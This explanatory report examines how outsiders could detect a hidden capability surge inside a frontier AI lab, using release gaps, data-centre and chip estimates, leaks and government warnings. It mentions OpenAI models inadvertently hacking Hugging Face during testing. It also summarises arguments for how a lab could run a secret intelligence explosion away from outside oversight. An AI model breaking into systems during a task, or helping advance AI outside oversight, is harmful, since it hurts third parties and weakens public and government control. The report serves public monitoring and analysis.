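# External indicators of a hidden capability surge inside an AI lab

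## What is a hidden capability surge, and how could anyone outside notice one?

A frontier AI developer, or lab for short, is a company that trains AI models at or near the best existing capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their staff use each new model before customers can, sometimes for months, and during that time everyone else has to judge the company by its older products. A capability surge happens when a lab's best internal model starts improving much faster than its earlier trend. The surge is hidden if the lab does not disclose it.

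Governments and rival companies plan around the pace of progress they can see. If the pace inside a lab doubled while its products kept improving at the same rate, those plans would be out of date. Outsiders can almost never test an internal model, so they have to look for indirect evidence of a surge in sources such as electricity contracts, job advertisements and product launch dates.

### From training run to product

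To train a model, a lab runs computers for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The lab can then use the model internally and later sell access to the public. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, explained that thieves can steal weights as soon as they exist and staff can misuse a model as soon as they can run it, so a safety test just before release comes too late to prevent either. METR also objected that labs develop models in secret and announce them only on release.

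The middle stage, internal deployment, is the one that matters for a surge. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The report describes uses ranging from light help with everyday questions to a virtual worker that takes over whole projects. Access can extend to the entire company or only to a few executives, and other AI systems may be among the users. The release gap is the time between a capability existing inside a lab and the public being able to use it. It was about six months for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

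Stix and colleagues expected the gap to grow. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that can do their work may earn more inside the company than on sale. And if the first lab to reach human-level AI takes most of the market, selling the best model gives competitors a useful tool. They acknowledged in April 2025 that they had little public evidence for this. By November 2026, Mills (2026) had more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, but the motive was different, because many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely.

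### How progress could feed on itself

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments (largely work on code and data), running them, and analysing the results. Automating AI research means giving this work to AI systems. A better model can do more of it, so the next model arrives sooner and can do even more. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, this loop speeds up until AI far surpasses human ability.

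The loop can keep accelerating only if better models add research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find. Improvements get harder to find because researchers use up the easy ideas first. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from empirical evidence that the loop could keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible but identify two things that limit it. Experiments need computing power, which extra researchers do not provide, and organisations lose time fitting new tools into real work.

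To illustrate the scale, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, meaning that a lab needs a third of the computing power to train a model of the same performance. They then suppose that an internal model takes over part of the research and the yearly factor rises from three to nine. Efficiency now grows by a factor of 9^*t* in *t* years, and 9^*t* = 3 gives *t* = 0.5, so the lab makes a year's worth of the old progress in six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress. Doubling is a better description, since the same progress takes half the time; tripling the rate would mean a factor of 27 a year, and a year's worth of the old progress would take four months. Anyone who quotes a speed-up factor (how many times faster capability improves than in some stated earlier period) needs to make clear which way they calculated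 it.

Experts disagree about how far the loop will go. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on the question held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Some observers expect full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others, in CSET's summary, regard AI in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter about AI research automation. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the letter's argument begins with the claim that these companies are close to fully automating AI research. Even if that claim is true, it does not establish how much acceleration would follow.

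### A high level and a fast rate

Outsiders often confuse a lab that is far ahead of its own products with a lab that is speeding up. Suppose a lab's best internal model gains 12 points a year on some scale of capability, and its products trail that model by three months. The lab's hidden lead is its rate of gain multiplied by the release gap, which comes to 3 points. If the hidden lead later grows to 9 points, the lab may still be gaining 12 points a year but holding its models back for nine months, or it may still release after three months but be gaining 36 points a year. Only the second case is a surge, but someone who sees a single unreleased model can't tell which it is, because the lead is 9 points in both.

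A lengthening release gap can hide a surge completely. Suppose the lab doubles its rate of progress but also grows more cautious, so that the gap lengthens by half a month every month. Once the faster models start to reach the public, the two changes cancel out and the products improve at the old pace. If the lab instead keeps its old gap and release schedule, each new product improves on the last by more than before.

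A single impressive result is evidence of how capable a model is. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model, Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Mills rightly cites this as a public display of what unreleased models can do, but it does not show when the model became that strong or how long the previous step in capability took.

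To estimate a rate of progress, an observer needs scores and dates for several models, and even then the estimate can depend on one of them. Anthropic scored its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and found that scores rose at a steady rate until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of those scores, gives the company's estimates of how much faster they then rose. With the bend in the trend placed at the model Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the same scores but the bend placed at its successor, Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, more than twice the first estimate. A jump like that may also be temporary.

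Data from more models makes a change in pace easier to confirm, but those models take time to arrive. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, and for years this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months. METR noted early on that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the idea stayed speculative because it had only six data points. Results from later models supported it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the updated figures, puts the newer doubling time at about 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old trend.

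Access to internal data reduces uncertainty about a surge but does not remove it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Outsiders who work from a few public releases will probably produce less reliable estimates.

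### Where the signals sit

The causes and consequences of a surge form a chain. A lab raises money and obtains hardware. It uses some of the computing power for experiments, training and AI agents that do the lab's own research (research compute), and the rest to answer customers' requests (serving compute). People and agents use the research compute to run experiments that produce a more capable model, which staff then use internally. That use begins to have effects outside the company, and the lab may eventually release the model.

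| Link in the chain | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|
| Money and hardware | Funding rounds, chip orders, data centres, electricity contracts |
| Allocation of compute | Research and serving costs in financial filings, limits on customers' use |
| Research activity | Hiring, departures, a change in what the lab publishes |
| Capability | Very little, unless the lab publishes scores or admits an evaluator |
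| Internal use | Tighter security, figures on how much of its code AI writes |
| Effects outside | Scientific results, security incidents |
| Release | Launch dates, the size of the step between products |

Executives' statements and leaks have no fixed place in the table because they can be about any link in the chain. Internal use also feeds back into research activity, and this loop could turn one good model into a surge.

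Signals near the top of the table tend to come early but have many innocent explanations, while those near the bottom are closer to capability itself but may come too late. The early signals may also not appear at all. Stix and colleagues argue that a lab could achieve an intelligence explosion almost entirely through better software, without unusual hardware purchases, and that it "may not produce any externally visible warning shots". But if a shortage of computing power for experiments limits research, as some of the economists' work that Chan and colleagues cite suggests, a lab in a surge has good reason to move chips from customers to research, and its allocation of compute should shift even if the total does not. Chan and colleagues name that allocation and the number of researchers as the measures that third parties could most feasibly estimate from public sources. For most other measures,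 outsiders rely on what CSET calls "patchy, voluntary" releases of information by the companies.

### What a signal is worth

An everyday example helps show how much a signal should change someone's mind. Suppose you wonder whether a neighbour is about to move out. In any month, 1 household in 100 on your street moves. This is the base rate, meaning how often something happens in ordinary conditions. You then notice a stack of flattened cardboard boxes in the neighbour's hall. Such a stack appears in 60 in 100 households that are about to move and 3 in 100 that aren't, because people also buy furniture and clear out attics. The likelihood ratio is 60/3 = 20, which means the boxes are 20 times as probable if your neighbour is moving as if not.

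Before you saw the boxes, the odds that your neighbour was moving were 1 to 99. The boxes multiply those odds by 20, which gives 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%, so your neighbour is still probably staying.

A leading indicator of a capability surge becomes visible before the surge begins, and a lagging indicator only afterwards. When a neighbour moves out, the boxes are a leading indicator. A new name on the doorbell is a lagging indicator, with a far higher likelihood ratio, but it appears only after the neighbour has gone.

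Data centre construction is conspicuous, but it is weak evidence of a hidden surge because all the large labs are building data centres. A lab would almost certainly have construction under way whether or not it was in a surge, so the likelihood ratio of construction alone is close to one, and seeing it barely changes the odds. An observer would need more specific evidence, such as a purchase that the lab's customers and ordinary training plans could not explain.

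### Could a lab keep a surge secret?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a secret explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". A lab might want secrecy because news of a breakthrough would spur rivals to race harder, or because it fears theft by a hostile state. It might also fear that its own government would shut the project down or take it over. The government might itself ask for secrecy, for military reasons. Some labs may lose interest in selling their best model once it is more useful for research.

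The post then lists the obstacles. Labs may need customers' interactions to train good models. They have to keep raising money, which is easier with a popular product. Hundreds of employees would know, and some would talk. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out, and nobody can hide a data centre the size of a small town.

The author has an answer to most of these. A lab could keep its best model to itself while selling weaker, cheaper ones. The author's very rough estimate of the cost of an explosion is $10 billion to $100 billion, and private investors have financed projects of that size before, including the Channel Tunnel at $21 billion in today's money. A small human team could direct thousands of AI workers, which can keep secrets better than people because a lab can monitor everything they do and erase their memories. The data centres would be visible, but a building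 that serves customers looks much like one full of AI researchers. An outsider might calculate that a lab has far too much computing power for the products it sells, but the author thinks this would be very hard because it requires knowing how much computing power each model needs and how many people use it.

The answer about staff seems to me the weakest, at least early in a surge, because it assumes AI has already replaced most of the people who might leak.

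A sudden jump seems unlikely to one commenter on the post, who also expects competition to shrink the reward for being slightly ahead, since cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. The commenter doubts that labs would keep a surge secret, granting that abstract arguments settle little but arguing that experience so far counts against it. That was a fair argument in 2025, when, according to the post, labs rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. It is weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI are both reported to have far stronger models than they sell. Neither company has hidden that these models exist, and both have publicized the models' work in mathematics. Anthropic also let METR examine its pace of research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

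## How far ahead of the public have unreleased models been?

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spent months inside their labs before release. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) attributes this delay to the time labs need to test models for safety, find out what they can do and refine them. So Anthropic and OpenAI having stronger models than they sell is not a warning sign in itself. It would become one if the delay grew much longer than usual, or if an unreleased model were further ahead than the usual delay could explain.

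Labs rarely publish the date when staff first used a model, so outsiders usually have to measure the gap from the first public trace, such as an announcement. Most gaps in this table are therefore minimums. For models that are still unreleased, the gap runs to 5 December 2026.

| Model | First known internal use | First public trace | General release | Gap | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
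| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, when training ended | February 2023, inside Microsoft's Bing | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | OpenAI gave the training date at release |
| Mathematics-olympiad model (OpenAI) | By July 2025 | July 2025 | No identifiable date | More than 1 month | OpenAI announced its result |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Before 7 April 2026 | A leak before 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, through Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class | At least 9 weeks | The leak, then Anthropic's announcement |
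| Model behind the 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | By 6 October 2026 | 6 October 2026 | None | At least 60 days, still open | OpenAI posted its work |
| Claude behind the Riemann proof (Anthropic) | By 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | None | At least 15 days, still open | An Anthropic mathematician announced the proof |

### The cases behind the dates

GPT-4 is the only model in the table whose training end date and release date are both known. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it to paying ChatGPT users the following March. The gap was closer to seven months than the commonly quoted six, which is the time OpenAI said it spent making the model safer and more reliable. Some people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft built an early version into its Bing search engine in February and confirmed this only in March.

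In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. GPT-5, launched in August, was a different model, and according to AI Frontiers the olympiad model was then still months from release. OpenAI's products have since overtaken it, although this can't be dated to a single launch. A lab can also retire a research model without ever releasing it and use its methods in a later product.

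Claude Mythos Preview is also hard to date, in its case because Anthropic released it in stages. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but limited it to a few major technology companies, through Project Glasswing, because of the risks of broad access. Meanwhile, customers had Opus 4.6, which had been available since February. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, so the gap was at least nine weeks for most of what Mythos Preview could do. But Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not get the model's full capabilities.

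In early September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a similar split for its Astra model. It would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. When a model's abilities are released on different dates, an observer has to decide which date matters.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. The model was still unreleased when Mills wrote about it in late November.

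The starting date is least certain for the Riemann proof. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced it, called the timing "horrible" but said "I just could not live if I waited even longer", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). So he had the proof for some time before announcing it, and the model he used is older than the proof.

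Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, described how a similar model, an unreleased research version of Claude, had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the non-obvious points where a particular function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians had already proved this for at least 41.6% of those points. Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, using techniques that Anthropic did not expect to lead to a full proof.

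Outsiders can't tell whether the same model succeeded in November. If it did, its gap was 117 days on 5 December, and its first attempt must have failed for some reason other than the model itself, such as too little time, computing power or human help. If Alpöge used a newer model, Anthropic's internal models went from failing at the problem to solving it in about three and a half months, which would be evidence of fast progress as well as high capability.

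### How much progress fits inside an ordinary gap?

The table is too small to give a reliable average. But it includes a seven-month gap from well before anyone suspected a surge, so a model that has been inside a lab for two or four months is not unusual.

A lab's hidden lead depends on how fast its models improve as well as how long it holds them back. Suppose a lab holds a model back for seven months and keeps improving its internal models. At METR's older pace, with task length doubling every seven months, its best internal model could then handle tasks twice as long as its product could. At the newer pace, which is twice as fast, it could handle tasks four times as long, and a nine-week gap would let it handle tasks about 1.5 times as long.

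Mills's sources claim that unreleased models are "far more powerful" than public ones. A fourfold advantage would fit that description, and progress at the pace already visible in public data would produce it over an ordinary delay before release. The advantage would be evidence of a hidden surge only if it were larger than that or the delay were much shorter.

### The traces that internal models leave

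A mathematical proof is the easiest trace of an internal model to verify, because checking it doesn't require access to the model. Labs often supply the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code for a proof of more than 250,000 pages. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics.

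Outsiders can't tell from a proof how often the model fails. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Someone who had seen only the ten best papers would have thought it far more reliable. In the case of the Riemann proof, outsiders don't know how many other famous problems Claude tried and failed to solve.

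A sudden rise in publicly catalogued security flaws is a less reliable sign. It can happen when a lab uses a strong model to search widely used programs for flaws, as it did after Project Glasswing began. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June 2026. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and had launched without leading to a catastrophe.

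The reviewers, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. They judged that Mythos Preview had made a large and real jump in exploiting flaws, to about seven months ahead of the trend and well past GPT-5.5. They considered the practical gain in finding flaws unclear, because Anthropic had put more than $100 million into its security initiative, and a search on that scale would probably have found many more flaws even with an older model.

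A model is seven months ahead of trend if models improving at the earlier pace would have reached the same level seven months later. This is different from a seven-month release gap. Mythos Preview could be that far ahead because Anthropic had started improving its models faster, or because this one model was unusually good at one skill. Part of the lead could also come from the timing of the announcement. If a lab normally waits three months before revealing a model and then reveals one immediately, that model will look three months ahead of trend even though progress inside the lab has not changed.

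Other assessments leave the same doubt about the rate of progress. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up over earlier ones but said that cyber performance was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed. He also thought that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a trend break itself. If he is right, progress could slow again once labs reach the largest size they can afford.

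Security incidents during testing are a third kind of trace. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Mills attributes the incident to unreleased models. In late August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner. An incident like this shows that the lab had a model able to break into a real company by that date. It is weaker evidence that models are improving faster, because a lab that runs more tests, or runs them carelessly, will have more accidents even if its models have not improved.

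### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Governments sometimes learn what an internal model can do long before the public does, and their reactions can reveal it. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US code-breaking agency, and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers.

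An outsider who read the statement that day could tell that AI had found something, but not which companies, models or algorithms were involved. The push for new encryption was not a clear signal by itself, because President Trump had already signed an order in June to speed up the same move. Anthropic had also published research two days earlier on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer kind of encryption, and many people wondered whether the warning was about that.

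On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms, which were already in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that his agency had learned of it through classified channels. Two days later, in a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government, but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

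Outsiders can still put rough limits on the delay. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the labs and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. If so, the talks began between ten weeks and six months before the public warning, although the labs may have had only early results at that point. Sources in a Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that the labs had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Anthropic had presumably found something worth stopping for by October, at least a month before the public heard of it.

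Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, called the warning "quite rare" in an interview with Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Its rarity makes it good evidence that unreleased models had gained an important new ability. Anthropic and OpenAI also backed the warning with a costly decision, bringing forward their systems' switch to the new encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

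The warning was weaker evidence of how far that ability went. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. VandeHei says it had not, but that the companies believed they plausibly could crack it with enough computing power.

Whether it pointed to a surge is even less clear. According to VandeHei, at least three companies told the government that they were progressing much faster on the relevant mathematics than they had expected. That claim concerns the rate of progress, but only in one field and relative to unpublished expectations. Two labs also reached their findings separately within months of each other, which points more to models improving across the industry than to one lab suddenly pulling ahead.

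There had also been a public hint of this ability in the summer. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to seriously weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use, but anyone who had read the paper would have been less surprised in December.

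### What the known cases leave out

A table compiled in mid-November 2026, even with every known case from cryptography added, would not have included the discoveries behind the December warning. Several companies and government agencies knew about them, yet they stayed secret for months. There may be other findings of this kind that no government has reason to mention.

Labs chose to disclose most of the cases in the table, and they are more likely to disclose a result when it brings them prestige and does them little harm. A famous proof meets both conditions, but an internal model that is very good at AI research might not, because publishing its results could help competitors. Skill at AI research is also the ability that would matter most for a surge. The known cases are therefore better evidence about mathematics and hacking than about whether AI has started to speed up the labs' own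 work.

Selection also distorts the measured lengths of the gaps. Suppose a lab always holds its models for six months before release, and the first public trace of each one is equally likely to appear at any point in that time. An outsider who counts from the first trace will measure three months on average, half the true figure. Long gaps are also more likely to get into the table, because a model that stays internal for a year has more time to leave a trace than one that stays internal for a month. This pushes the average up, and nobody knows which error is larger.

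The length of a gap may not reflect the lab's own plans. VandeHei reports that the NSA occasionally delays unreleased models and that the government has rejected or pulled back several, without saying so publicly. An outsider might take such a delay as a sign that the lab was hiding a breakthrough or had run into technical trouble, when it was waiting for permission.

Information that labs did not choose to release is a useful check on the evidence above. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at the AI company xAI, according to AI Frontiers. Many may have been variants of one another, and the count doesn't show how capable they were. But the leak illustrates how few internal models ever appear in a table like this one. Security incidents can also provide such information, because the victim may report what happened even if the lab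 would prefer to keep quiet.

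## What do chips, data centres and electricity purchases reveal?

Outsiders can estimate a lab's total computing power better than almost anything else about it, even if the lab delays announcing its results. Satellites can photograph its data centres without its permission. The largest sites need as much electricity as a city, and their builders have to apply for permits that are often public. It is harder to work out from total computing power how capable the lab's models are.

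### How outsiders measure a site

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* describes how researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat that the site has to remove.

Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove, based on features such as the number and size of its fans. Multiplying this figure by the number of units, and allowing for heat from power supplies and lighting, gives the site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to its computing hardware. For a Google site in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the model predicted 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in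 a permit.

Permits and grid records help where images are unclear. Backup diesel generators pollute, so data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Requests for grid connections also show how much power a site expects to need, but that figure includes cooling. Epoch AI assumes by default that a facility needs 1.2 times its IT power if a large cloud company such as Google runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. At 1.4 times, a 280 MW connection supports only 200 MW of computing.

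Paperwork can be incomplete or out of date. In April 2026, campaign groups sued xAI over gas turbines it was running in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its data centres. The groups believed there were 33 turbines. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and the website Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.

Chip sales offer another way to estimate a total. Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, has disclosed that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue between the big cloud companies, then checks the result against their capital spending. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could verify AI treaties, reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had identified the facilities that housed only 15% of them.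 Epoch AI's database has since grown, and on 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A 10 MW site can hold the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, measured by peak speed. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so one site small enough to escape notice would add less than 1% to its total, though dozens could matter more.

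### From chillers to a training run

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is a good test of the method because the company later disclosed how many chips it had installed. By 8 September 2025, the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, which could support about 200 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

To turn power into chips, an observer needs to know how much power each chip uses, including its share of the server and network. The likely chip was Nvidia's B200. SpaceXAI had added 30,000 of those to its older site nearby in July, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* raises that site's estimated IT power from 278 to 340 MW as a result. The extra 62 MW works out at about 2,070 watts per chip. Treating the 200 MW at Colossus 2 as IT power gives:

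200,000,000 W ÷ 2,070 W per chip ≈ 97,000 chips

SpaceX's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 chips. By that figure, the estimate, which started from a count of chillers, is only 12% too low.

The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice), times the length of the run in seconds. A B200 can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. There is no public utilisation figure for this site, so 40% is an assumption. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say that training runs can take three months or more, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. So a run that used the entire first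 cluster would come to:

97,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations

Each input except the peak speed is quite uncertain.

| Input | Central figure | Could be too high or low by a factor of | Source of the error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 200 MW | 1.4 | Epoch AI, for 80% of its estimates |
| Power per chip | 2,070 W | 1.2 | Assumption |
| Utilisation | 40% | 1.3 | Assumption |
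| Length of run | 90 days | 1.5 | Assumption |

If every error pushes the estimate in the same direction, the errors multiply to a factor of about 3.3, and the run could have used anywhere from 0.5 to 4.9 × 10²⁷ operations. Independent errors usually cancel to some extent. If the errors are independent and each factor in the table is an 80% range, the combined 80% range is a factor of about 1.9 either way, or roughly 0.8 to 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations.

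The calculation also assumes that a single run used every chip. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the S-1 that describes SpaceXAI training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while offering computing capacity there to other companies. If a run used only a quarter of the chips, the estimate would be four times too high, a bigger error than all those in the table combined.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

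Even rough estimates can settle a comparison when the difference is large enough. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares Colossus 2 with Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chip developer Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, which left four buildings with an estimated 286 MW of IT capacity.

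Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then looks for signs that the buildings were in use. One satellite image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed coloured "ghosts" on the fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Epoch AI also treats parked cars at one building as a sign of activity. These signs suggest that three of the four buildings were running. Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the area, which lowers its estimate of the power in use to 170 MW.

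Cottier and Bye inferred the type of chip at Horinger from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's 1.1 million. Their 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the upper end is only 13% of Colossus 2's total, so Horinger is clearly much smaller.

Horinger has 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2, but judging by power alone would overestimate its relative computing power by about two and a half times, because its Huawei chips do less computation per watt.

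Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 also differ. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November, lists 946 MW, while an undated page lists 1,246 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

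### Who is using the chips?

An accurate estimate of a site can still mislead if the observer assigns the site to the wrong lab. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the terms for a particular site are often secret.

A lab can gain computing power without any major visible change to a data centre, and Colossus 1 is the clearest example. SpaceXAI owns the data centre's chips, equivalent to about 276,000 H100s, but on 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of them. As of mid-June, Epoch AI could see no major changes to the site since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building. Without the announcement, an observer would still have counted the chips as SpaceXAI's.

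That mistake would have been large for both companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI used 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had a million or more. Colossus 1 was equal to about two-fifths of xAI's total and up to about a quarter of Anthropic's.

The division is harder still when companies share a site. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2. Robonomics' *SpaceX*, an analysis of the S-1, infers that Anthropic rents about 95,000 chips there. This figure assumes that Anthropic's contract covers all 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 and that the rest of its chips are at Colossus 2. Satellite images can't confirm the split. Either party can end Anthropic's contract with 90 days' notice, so even an accurate division could soon be out of date.

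Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with products such as recommendation systems. Google as a whole had far more computing power than OpenAI, but Epoch AI couldn't tell whether DeepMind did.

The best estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity comes from the company rather than from satellites. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had a capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI converted the 2025 figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the specifications of the chips available at the time. Epoch AI's evidence on Anthropic's capacity is weaker, and includes a 1.4 GW estimate from an internal OpenAI memo.

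### How much warning does construction give?

Ordinary data centres take years to build and connect. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the building shell in most US markets and an average wait of four years for power. AI companies can move much faster. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and probably had the first cluster running by 19 October, less than eight months later. It used gas turbines to get power quickly.

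Other intervals are shorter. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes a site starts operating 150 days after the builders finish the roof. For most chips, it allows about three months between sale and use. So someone who saw the land clearing at Colossus 2 had almost eight months' notice of the computing power. If training took another three months, they had about eleven months' notice of the first large model the site could produce.

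Plans to build a data centre don't guarantee that the computing power will arrive. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, and OpenAI pulled out of an expansion in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI cites as evidence that plans can change even after construction begins. Renting an existing site gives much less notice than building one. Anthropic expected access to Colossus 1 within the same month it announced the deal.

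Data centre construction is a leading indicator of computing capacity, but not necessarily of a capability surge. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the existing trend in its models' capability already reflects that growth. Only unusually fast growth in computing power would be a reason to expect unusually fast progress, and even then the lab might use the extra capacity to serve customers.

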